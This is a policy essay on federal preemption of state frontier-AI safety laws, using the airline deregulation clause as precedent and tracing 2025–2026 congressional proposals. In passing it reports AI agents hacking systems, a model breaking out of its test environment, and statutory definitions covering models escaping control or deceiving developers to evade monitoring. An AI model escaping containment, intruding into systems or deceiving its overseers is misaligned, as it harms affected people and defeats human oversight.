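# What airline deregulation shows about federal preemption of state AI safety laws

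## Preemption, the airline clause and the state laws on frontier AI

Federal preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress and the states can both regulate most kinds of business, and where their rules conflict, the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution (Article VI, clause 2) gives federal law priority. Congress used this power broadly in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 (the 1978 Act), which ended federal control of air fares and routes and barred the states from regulating them. The Supreme Court has read that bar widely enough to cover most state consumer protection law, which leaves the US Department of Transportation (the Department) as the main government agency protecting airline passengers.

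Something similar may now happen to state laws on artificial intelligence. Since 2025 members of Congress and the White House have put forward several proposals to displace state laws on advanced AI, the latest of them the FRONTIER Act, which the policy advocate Knapp (2026), in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, describes as a comprehensive federal framework. The 1978 Act is a useful precedent because it is 48 years old. Courts have had time to settle much of what its words mean, and anyone can check how passengers fared without state law. (The comparison is loose in places. A cancelled flight is a far smaller harm than the ones AI safety laws address, and a passenger usually knows at once that the airline has failed.)

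### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute. Federal meat inspection law, for example, forbids states to impose slaughterhouse requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. The Supreme Court relied on that clause in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012) to block California's rules on pigs that cannot walk.

Implied preemption does not require a preemption clause. Courts infer it when a state rule conflicts with federal law or when federal law occupies the whole subject. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court found a conflict. The Department of Transportation had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of crash protection, so an injured driver could not argue under state law that Honda was negligent for leaving out an airbag. Nuclear power is the usual example of an occupied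 field. A state may turn down a new plant on economic grounds, but it may not set its own radiation safety standards.

States have more room to regulate when Congress sets a floor than when it sets a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require employers to pay more. The meat inspection clause is a ceiling, so states cannot require more than the federal rules do. Congress can also set the ceiling at zero by barring state rules and writing none of its own, as it deliberately did for air fares.

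Many statutes also carry a savings clause, which lists state laws or remedies that Congress leaves in force. Under the one in the federal car safety statute, a carmaker that meets every federal standard can still be sued under common law, the rules judges have developed case by case, including those on negligence and contract. But savings clauses can protect less than they seem to. The driver in *Geier* relied on this clause and lost, because the Court held that it did not prevent implied preemption where state and federal law conflict.

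For a long time, courts tended to side with the states in doubtful cases, under a presumption that Congress did not mean to preempt traditional state powers such as protecting health and safety. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court applied this presumption against preemption and upheld a Vermont jury's award to a musician who had lost part of an arm after a drug injection, although federal regulators had approved the drug's label. But in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Court refused to apply the presumption to an express preemption clause and relied only on the clause's plain wording. If an AI bill has such a clause, a state defending its law can no longer count on courts resolving doubts its way, so more depends on how the clause is drafted.

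### The words of the airline clause

The clause is now at 49 U.S.C. 41713(b)(1). It says that a state "may not enact or enforce a law, regulation, or other provision" with the force of law "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* (2023), a legal briefing for members of Congress. The same ban applies to cities, counties and multi-state authorities. The original 1978 wording was "rates, routes, or services". Congress changed the wording when it reorganized the transportation code in 1994 but did not intend to change the substance, and judges still use the older phrase.

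The words "related to" make the clause wider than "regulating" or "setting" would have. A state rule on how an airline advertises its fares is related to fares even though it doesn't set them. States also may not "enforce" such a law, so a state can conflict with the clause without passing anything new, for example if its attorney general applies a decades-old fraud statute to an airline. The clause has exceptions, including one for the powers states hold as owners of airports, but none for consumer protection.

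Federal aviation law also has a savings clause, 49 U.S.C. 40120(c), under which a federal remedy "is in addition to any other remedies provided by law". It comes from the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, passed when a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled fares and routes. The Congressional Research Service explains that states could also regulate airlines then because the act preserved existing state remedies. Congress kept the savings clause when it added the airline clause in 1978. Neither provision mentions the other, so the courts had to decide how far the savings clause still applied.

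The state laws most at stake were the ordinary statutes against unfair or deceptive business practices, which every state has. The attorney general enforces them, and in most states a cheated customer can also sue. These laws are generally applicable, meaning that they do not single out one industry. The same statute covers a car dealer who hides a fee and a gym that will not let members cancel. This generality is useful because the legislature does not have to foresee each new deceptive practice. States would routinely apply these laws to airlines that advertise misleading fares if the 1978 Act did not preempt them.

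### Three state laws on frontier AI

States can use the same general statutes against AI companies. Three states have also written laws specifically for frontier AI, the most capable models, which few companies can afford to train. California came first with SB 53, followed by New York with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington research group, compares these laws with the draft that became the FRONTIER Act and concludes that the draft's preemption clause would probably affect state laws of this kind most.

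The three share most of their definitions, almost word for word. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Whoever trains one is a frontier developer, and one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year is a large frontier developer. Most of the duties fall on the large ones. The laws are about catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

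- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or a serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight;
- escape from the control of its developer or user.

A large developer's main duty is to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework explains how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, how it secures unreleased models against theft, and how it handles the risks of using its own models internally. With each new model the developer must also publish a transparency report, which for a large developer includes a summary of its risk assessments. A large developer must also send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, by default every three months.

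None of the three laws sets a threshold for danger or specifies when a company must hold a model back. Each company writes its own rules, and the state can penalize it for breaking them or for making materially false statements about them. California's legislators were responding to uneven reporting by the major developers, which already published such frameworks voluntarily, according to the legislative findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the approach by arguing that the technology moves too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

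The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, outside checks and penalties.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
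| Filing of ownership and contact details | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones |

In December 2026, only California's law is in force. Its incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of safety incidents. A company may not retaliate against them for reporting a serious danger to the authorities, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. A court can award legal fees to an employee who sues and wins.

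New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on condition that the legislature amend it. The first version differed a good deal from California's law, and the amendment brought the two into line, according to *The new frontier* by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. New York did keep some features of its own. Under the amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a new office in the Department of Financial Services runs the program, and large developers share its cost. The office can write rules, including further reporting requirements, without another vote in the legislature. The law has no whistleblower section. EconoTimes's *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that, in preparation for January, the office has opened registration for large developers, and that Attorney General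 Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a law firm's briefing by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the company and its auditor may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But the audit tests whether the company has complied with the act's framework and disclosure rules, so a company that faithfully followed a lax framework could pass.

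In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. New York and Illinois expressly rule out a private right of action, so injured people cannot sue under those statutes themselves.

The states also expected Congress to act at some point. Each law lets a developer meet a federal standard instead of the state's if state officials find the federal standard substantially equivalent or stricter. In California and New York this option covers incident reporting, while in Illinois it covers the whole act, provided the federal standard includes comparable audits. A state that defers to federal law on these terms loses little protection. Preemption carries no such condition unless Congress writes one, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law preempts it.

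The list of reportable incidents is narrow. Theft or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially raises the catastrophic risk. So a model that broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody would often not be reportable.

General law has no such threshold. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a series of hacks by the company's AI agents that summer, as Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. Bonta accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety and of being a public nuisance, a centuries-old ground for suit in common law, according to Scripps News's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).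 The court has not yet ruled on the accusations, but whatever it decides, the case shows that a state's power over AI companies does not rest on the frontier statutes alone.

A federal clause could therefore displace the three frontier laws but still allow suits of this older kind, or it could displace both, as the airline clause displaced much of state consumer law. When Congress removes state law, what happens to people's protection, and how much does that depend on the clause's wording?

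## Federal proposals to displace state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Members of Congress have tried to preempt state AI laws several times since May 2025, but none of the proposals has become law. The earliest would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without replacing them with federal rules. The latest proposals, from November and December 2026, would impose federal duties on frontier developers and still let states require more of them.

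Senate procedure explains much of this history. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats after the 2024 election. In 2025 they tried to pass preemption without Democratic votes by attaching it to bills likely to pass anyway. In 2026 the main sponsors looked for Democratic partners and offered federal safety rules in exchange.

### The 2025 moratorium

House Republicans first wrote the moratorium into the budget bill that President Trump called "big, beautiful". With some exceptions, it would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The House passed the bill in May 2025. The bill contained no federal safety rules for AI, so states would have lost their laws without federal rules to replace them, much as happened with air fares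 in 1978.

Republicans put the moratorium on enforcing state AI laws in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority. But the Byrd Rule excludes provisions that affect the budget only incidentally, and a ban on enforcing state law costs the Treasury nothing. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition of federal grants. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), this backfired. The bill set aside $500 million for AI deployment, but opponents warned that a state that regulated AI could lose its share of the whole $42 billion federal program for extending broadband. The warning also led the parliamentarian, the Senate official who applies the Byrd Rule, to scrutinize the provision more closely.

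Some Republicans opposed the moratorium. Texas had just passed an AI law, due to take effect in 2026. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that State Senator Angela Paxton called Cruz's provision "federal overreach" and argued that Texas would be unable to enforce its new protections against AI-generated child pornography. U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had come out against the moratorium in June.

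Its loudest Republican critic was Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a state with its own law protecting musicians from AI imitation. On Sunday, 29 June, she and Cruz agreed on a shorter version. Axios (2025) reported that it would have lasted five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, image or likeness. But a state would have had to prove that such a law placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Advocacy groups argued that Tennessee could still lose the protections that the exemptions seemed to save. Blackburn dropped the deal on Monday. *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* (Andrews) reports that the Senate was by then already in its voting session on the bill.

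Blackburn then joined Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and Republican Susan Collins in proposing an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted it on 1 July by 99 to 1. Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025) identifies the one dissenter as Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina.

The 99–1 vote to strike the moratorium made state AI laws look safer in the Senate than they were. At least four Republicans had publicly opposed the moratorium by Monday night, and with all 47 Democrats that made 51 votes, enough to strike it. Once its supporters knew they would lose, they had nothing to gain by voting for it. Tillis was the only senator who did not vote to strike it, so Cruz must have done so, and he kept working for preemption afterwards. The episode does suggest that senators of both parties had trouble defending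 a ban that offered no federal protection in return. According to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025), Republican dissenters worried about deepfake videos, jobs and the rights of state governments.

### The defense bill

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so a provision attached to it has a good chance of becoming law. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported on 19 November that Republicans were circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. Trump publicly demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of fifty state regimes, although the proposal mainly concerned the powers states would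 give up.

The opposition was much the same as in the summer. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* describes pressure from within the Republican Party and from a campaign that included state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions, whistleblowers and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safety laws. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, called the measure controversial, and the leadership left it out of the defense bill in early December.

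### The executive order of 11 December 2025

Days later, on 11 December 2025, Trump issued an executive order, which directs federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress. The order cannot displace state law by itself, because only the Constitution, a treaty, an act of Congress or a regulation authorized by Congress can do that. It therefore pressures states through lawsuits and federal funding.

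The executive order directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful for some other reason. The order also directed the Department of Commerce to identify state AI laws that it considers "onerous". States with such laws would lose access to the broadband money that remains after the networks themselves are paid for. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their own grants. The order thus revived, without a vote in Congress, a narrower version of the threat to broadband funds that had failed in the Senate.

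The order has no end date, but a later president can revoke it. A court can also block parts of it, for example if it finds that an agency attached a condition to a grant without authorization from Congress.

Colorado was an early target. The order criticizes the state's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, or unlawful bias in automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined Elon Musk's company xAI in a lawsuit against the law. Colorado's legislature replaced the law in May, before a court had decided whether it was constitutional. A state can apparently retreat under such pressure without losing a case, though Colorado's legislators had also been arguing about the law among themselves since they passed it.

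The three states with frontier laws went ahead, and New York and Illinois enacted theirs after Trump had signed the order.

### The White House framework and Senator Blackburn's draft

The order also told White House officials to recommend legislation to Congress. On 20 March 2026 they published their framework, a short list of recommendations with no legal force. They asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", with no time limit on the preemption. Under the framework, states could not regulate the development of AI models or punish a developer for someone else's unlawful use of its model. They would keep their general laws that prohibit fraud and protect consumers and children, along with control over zoning and their own use of AI.

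In return, the White House proposed federal measures on other subjects, including children's safety online and the effect of data centers on electricity bills. It opposed creating a new federal agency to regulate AI. The framework offered little to people worried about catastrophic risk, because it would have ended the main state duties on frontier developers and added few federal ones.

Blackburn had published a much longer draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, the same week. Its preemption is narrower, covering state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk and on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a real person's voice or appearance. It also offers a good deal more in return, including a federal duty of care for AI developers, federal rights over digital replicas, and the Kids Online Safety Act, which Blackburn had promoted for years and which would require online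 platforms to protect minors. Blackburn, who had helped to defeat the moratorium, was therefore willing to preempt state laws if federal law covered children and artists, the groups she had tried to protect in 2025.

An omnibus like this also draws opposition from critics of each bill it contains. IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* describes press reports that Cruz first doubted the omnibus's chances in the Senate and later decided to back it. He was considering a markup of AI bills on 29 July, at which the committee would amend them and vote on whether to advance them. He cancelled the markup planned before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation. Blackburn's draft never reached a committee vote.

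### The Great American AI Act

In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption before Lori Trahan of Massachusetts joined him. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that Trahan said she joined because of the cyber capabilities of Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release in April because of its ability to hack.

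Obernolte and Trahan, joined by two other members from each party, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Obernolte's office describes the draft as a way to collect comments before introducing a bill, in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The proposed preemption would last three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It is aimed at state laws that impose obligations on AI developers, and the law firm DLA Piper concludes in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that it could displace the three frontier laws.

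This draft offered federal duties for frontier developers in exchange. It also included several existing bipartisan bills on subjects such as cybersecurity, AI education, fraud and whistleblower protection. One of them would write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. The office so far exists only by administrative decision.

The draft met objections from both sides. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers did not expect it to get out of committee, because parts of the industry and leading House Democrats opposed it. The sponsors had little power to advance it. IAPP's *A view from DC* noted that both sit on the House subcommittee that handles the subject,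 but neither holds a leadership post there.

### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft in response to comments and kept mainly the parts about the Commerce Department. On 23 July 2026 they introduced it as H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. The same six members sponsored it, three from each party. Unlike the earlier AI framework proposals from the White House and from Blackburn, it was a formally introduced bill with support from both parties.

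The bill would set what its sponsors call a "uniform national standard" for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk. The sponsors said in a release collected by Capitol Releases that they had narrowed its preemption of state law since June. The narrowing probably helps states with AI laws on other subjects more than it helps California, New York and Illinois, because the frontier laws in those three states mostly require transparency, audits and incident reports.

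The federal regulation offered in exchange for preemption had now grown. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, lists risk-management frameworks, model cards (published descriptions of a model and its tests), independent audits and incident reporting, with the heaviest duties on the largest developers. Whether the bill covers a company would depend partly on how much it spends on AI research. The developers would report serious incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department.

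The bill's sponsors gave different reasons for supporting it. Obernolte stressed clear rules for companies, and Scott Peters, a California Democrat, wanted to avoid a "fifty-state patchwork". Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to an incident that week in which an advanced AI system broke out of its developer's test environment and reached systems it was not supposed to touch. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill an imperfect first step and argued that Congress needed something that could pass.

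The bill then drew some outside support, including from Public Knowledge, an advocacy group for internet users. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day the sponsors introduced it, but LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a legislative tracking page, showed no further step by September.

### The Senate talks

In September attention moved to the Senate, where Thune, Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own bill. They did not publish a text, so its terms are known only from press reports. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that relied on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. According to Reuters, the bill would override state AI laws, but it was not clear from the report how many or for how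 long.

The senators' offer in return went further than the FRONTIER Act in one respect. Developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also stop the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could contest the decision in federal court. None of the three state frontier laws gives officials such a power. A state that gave up its disclosure rules for this federal veto might consider itself better off, depending on who held the veto and whether they were willing to use it. The negotiators were still discussing how strong the power should be and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models.

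The talks stalled in September. On the 9th Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, publicly raised objections. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, saw the dispute over how far the bill should go as a sign of trouble for what was still the most likely route to legislation that year. A few days later Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump still opposed regulation. By 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar had acknowledged that the talks were at a standstill, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress.

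In October *Politico* published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market. Hashim worries more that Congress would not soon return to the subject after passing a weak statute.

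### The position in early December 2026

Democrats won the midterm elections in November, and their majorities take over on 3 January 2027. The present Congress ends that day, and every bill it has not enacted lapses, including H.R. 9925. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it will need new committee action under Democratic chairs.

Trahan had already begun revising her bill. On 19 November she released a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised that the full text would follow, according to her press release, carried by Targeted News Service. The revised bill would set a floor instead of a ceiling, so states could keep stronger laws. This reverses the central bargain of the July bill, in which companies accepted federal duties in exchange for a single national standard.

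On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of a competing bill, the SAFE AI Act. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks for frontier developers. It adds emergency authority for the government to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs calling it "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy defends the bill partly by arguing that it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards, the same kind of argument that Republicans in Texas and Tennessee had used against the moratorium.

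On 2 December, the three sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released a discussion draft of its full text, according to Beyer's announcement. They have not yet introduced it as a bill.

A Democratic majority can choose which of these texts the committees take up. It will still need 60 votes in the Senate for most bills, and either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Trump has spent a year trying to remove state AI laws, so he would have little reason to sign a bill that leaves them all in force. A bill that limits how strict state laws can be would appeal to him more, but Democrats would then have to decide how much federal protection would justify losing the state laws.

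## Why Congress barred state airline regulation, and how far the reasons apply to AI

When Congress passed the 1978 Act, it wanted airlines to set their own fares and choose their own routes, rather than to replace state protection with federal protection. It barred state regulation so that no state could bring back the old controls, which were mostly federal and which Congress had seen in operation for forty years.

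### Fares and routes under the Civil Aeronautics Board

Congress put the airlines under federal control in 1938, when politicians and airline executives feared that unrestrained competition would ruin a young industry. The agency that became the Civil Aeronautics Board (the Board) decided which airlines could fly each route and what they could charge. *How Airline Markets Work...Or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2007) describes how the Board protected existing airlines. The sixteen airlines already flying the main routes kept them, and in practice the Board admitted no new national airline for the next four decades. To join a rival's route, an airline had to show that the rival would not suffer. In 1958 a single airline carried at least 90% of the passengers on 23 of the 100 largest routes, and two airlines together carried that share on another 57.

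The Board approved most of the fare increases that airlines requested. It usually rejected discounts, which it considered unfair to competitors or to passengers who paid full price. Airlines could not charge less for flights on older, slower planes. In the early 1970s the Board adopted a formula, the Standard Industry Fare Level, that based fares on distance and average industry costs. The formula allowed airlines a 12% return and assumed that they would fill 55% of their seats.

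High fares did not make the airlines especially profitable. Since they could not compete on price, they offered more flights and newer planes, and the extra cost used up the margin. When the Board raised fares to restore profits, airlines added yet more flights. By the early 1970s they were filling fewer than half their seats. Judging by what they bought after 1978, most passengers would have preferred a cheaper ticket to an empty seat beside them.

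The Board did not control fares on flights that stayed inside one state. Within California, airlines could set fares with little interference from the state's own regulator. The researcher Michael Levine pointed out in 1965 that Pacific Southwest Airlines charged $11.43 between Los Angeles and San Francisco. The cheapest ticket between Boston and Washington, a route 59 miles longer and flown with the same kind of plane, cost $24.65.

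Los Angeles to San Francisco was then the busiest air route in the world, and heavy traffic helps keep costs down, so this one comparison proves little. In 1972 the economist Theodore Keeler estimated what competitive airlines would have to charge on different routes. His estimates came within about 3% of the real fares on unregulated routes, whereas the Board's 1968 fares were between 20% and nearly 100% above competitive cost. GAO, Congress's auditor, updated Keeler's study in 1977 and reached a similar conclusion in *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible in the United States*. Southwest Airlines, which began flying within Texas in 1971, also charged low fares outside the Board's control.

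Reform had support in both parties. Gerald Ford's Republican administration blamed high fares partly on "long years of excessive economic regulation", according to a document in the Ford Presidential Library's *Airline Regulatory Reform* file. The Democratic senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the Board in 1975. Organized labor and most major airlines opposed reform, according to a panel discussion in the magazine *Regulation* (1977). By then the Board had begun to approve discounts, and it moved faster under Alfred Kahn, an economist whom President Carter appointed chairman in 1977. The 1978 Act phased out the Board's control of routes and fares and closed the agency in 1985.

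### Why Congress kept the states out

Before 1978 states could regulate fares for trips within their borders, even on airlines that also flew between states. If Congress had removed only the federal controls, an airline flying from Chicago to Dallas and on to Houston might have set its own fare for the first flight and needed Texas's approval for the second. Other states could have started regulating once the Board was gone.

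The 1978 Act called for "maximum reliance on competitive market forces". In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that Congress had added the airline clause to stop states from reversing deregulation through rules they wrote themselves. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, described the danger more specifically in 1995, saying that states would frustrate deregulation by "establishing or maintaining economic regulations of their own". Economic regulation means control of prices, routes and entry into the business.

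A second reason, uniformity, is easier to find in the records of 1984, when Congress arranged the closing of the Board. According to a House report quoted in *Fly To London For $298* (Blacker, 1995), consumer rules that varied from state to state would be "confusing and burdensome to airline passengers, as well as to the airlines". Congress therefore transferred the Board's power over deceptive practices to the Department. It left fares to competition but did not rely on competition to prevent deception.

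The 1978 Act also left safety regulation alone. In 1958 Congress had given safety to the agency now called the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and left fares and routes to the Board. It made a similar distinction when it barred state economic regulation of trucking in 1994. A member of the House explained in the Congressional Record (1994) that states could still regulate truck safety, the routing of hazardous cargo and minimum insurance.

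### What happened to fares

Fares fell after deregulation, but they had been falling before. Economists usually measure fares by what airlines earn for carrying one passenger one mile. Borenstein and Rose calculate that this figure, after inflation, fell by 3.4% a year from 1976 to 1986, while traffic grew by 8.2% a year. In the decade before, fares fell by 2.2% a year and traffic grew by 9.1% a year.

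Critics of deregulation emphasize that fares were already falling before it. *Written Testimony of William J. McGee*, submitted to a Senate committee in 2023 for the American Economic Liberties Project, an antimonopoly group, states that the decline slowed after deregulation. Borenstein and Rose's figures contradict this for the decades on either side of 1976, but they also show that fares fell 2.5% a year from 1986 to 2005, only a little faster than under the Board.

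A better test compares actual fares with those the Board would have set in the same years. *The Economic Effects of Airline Deregulation* (Morrison and Winston, 1986) made this comparison and found that lower fares and better service were worth about $6 billion a year to travelers, and that airlines gained about $2.5 billion a year. The same economists later estimated that fares were 22% lower than they would have been under continued regulation, a result that the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Airline Deregulation* cites approvingly.

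Borenstein and Rose found that average fares in 2005 were about 30% below those given by the Board's fare formula, which the Department still updates. That difference would make travelers about $28 billion better off in that year. They also showed that this estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. The formula assumes that airlines fill 55% of their seats, but in 2005 they filled 77%. If regulators had passed on the savings from fuller planes, the formula fare would drop by 23% and the gain to travelers by about 72%, to roughly $8 billion. Because of discounts, average coach fares in 1977 were also already about 15% below the formula, and allowing for that alone would remove about half of the original gain.

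The correction for fuller planes is probably too severe. Airlines flew half-empty planes partly because they could not compete on price, and nothing in the Board's record suggests that it would have solved this problem. Borenstein and Rose also note that the formula assumes productivity gains would have happened anyway, which understates the value of deregulation. It seems safe to conclude that the average passenger gained a lot, but the size of the gain is uncertain by a factor of several. The gain was also uneven, with about 26% of economy passengers in 2005 paying more than the formula fare for their route.

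None of these studies isolates the effect of the airline clause. They compare outcomes with and without federal fare control, and much of the gain came from interstate fares, which the states had never controlled. The results support Congress's decision to stop regulating fares and to stop states from doing so. They provide no evidence that passengers gained from losing state protection against misleading advertisements.

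### Mergers and small cities

Deregulation brought in 47 new airlines by 1984, most of which soon failed or merged. The Department, which then reviewed airline mergers, approved eight from 1986 onward. Morrison and Winston (1989), in *Enhancing the Performance of the Deregulated Air Transportation System*, estimated how six of them affected travelers. They compared the flights travelers chose for 3,593 round trips on five routes in 1983 with the other flights available, and inferred how much travelers valued features such as lower fares, shorter trips and frequent-flier miles. They then used these values to weigh each merger's higher fares against benefits such as easier connections. They estimated that three of the mergers left travelers worse off. The other three helped travelers, but only on the assumption that airlines would keep awarding frequent-flier miles and that the government would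 not tax the miles.

Five routes are a weak basis for a national conclusion, but the study identifies a cause the Department could have controlled. Morrison and Winston blame lenient merger policy rather than deregulation itself. In *Competition Without Apology* (1991), Kleit, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, agreed that there were competitive problems but saw no fundamental flaw in deregulation. A former deregulator writing in The American Prospect (1992) was less sure and wondered whether the industry would become "a series of shared monopolies".

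By 2005 that had not happened on the average route. On Borenstein and Rose's measure of concentration, where 1 means a single airline, the average fell from 0.61 in 1979 to 0.43 in 1986 and then rose to about 0.50. But fares stayed higher at airports that one airline dominated, and these figures predate the mergers that absorbed Northwest, Continental and US Airways. According to McGee, American, Delta, Southwest and United, with their partners, have 80% of the domestic market.

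Small cities had reason to fear losing flights because the Board had used profitable routes to reward airlines for flying unprofitable ones. To keep some of these flights going, Congress created Essential Air Service, a subsidy program that was meant to be temporary but still exists. Airlines reorganized around large hub airports, so smaller airports lost some direct flights to each other but gained frequent connections through the hubs. Fares also fell more on long routes than on short ones. McGee argues that entire regions now lack fair access to air travel. National averages can't test this claim, since they would look good even if a few dozen towns had lost almost all their flights.

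Accident rates kept falling after the 1978 Act, although opponents had warned that airlines under price pressure would skimp on maintenance. Borenstein and Rose give two explanations, that the FAA still regulated safety directly and that airlines knew passengers would avoid a dangerous carrier.

### The case for one national AI rule

Supporters of preempting state AI laws rely more on the differences between those laws than on the benefits of competition. The R Street Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, argued in November that state and federal policymakers had made more than 1,100 AI proposals that year, and that states could not agree on what "high-risk" means or who counts as a "developer". A large company can pay lawyers to deal with these differences, but a start-up may not be able to. R Street also objects that a company selling one product nationwide has to satisfy the strictest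 state, which lets California make policy for the whole country. It adds that federal officials have more expertise in AI safety, and that slower American development would help China. Under the federal framework it supports, states would keep their general laws on fraud, civil rights and product safety.

*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) looks for these reasons in the history of earlier technologies, including nuclear power, car emissions and genetically modified food. Congress has usually preempted state law because state rules conflicted, because one outlier state was setting national policy, or because a subject needed federal expertise. In September 2025, the paper found little conflict among state AI laws. Most were narrow, with many aimed at sexual imagery or political advertising, and only Colorado imposed broad duties on developers.

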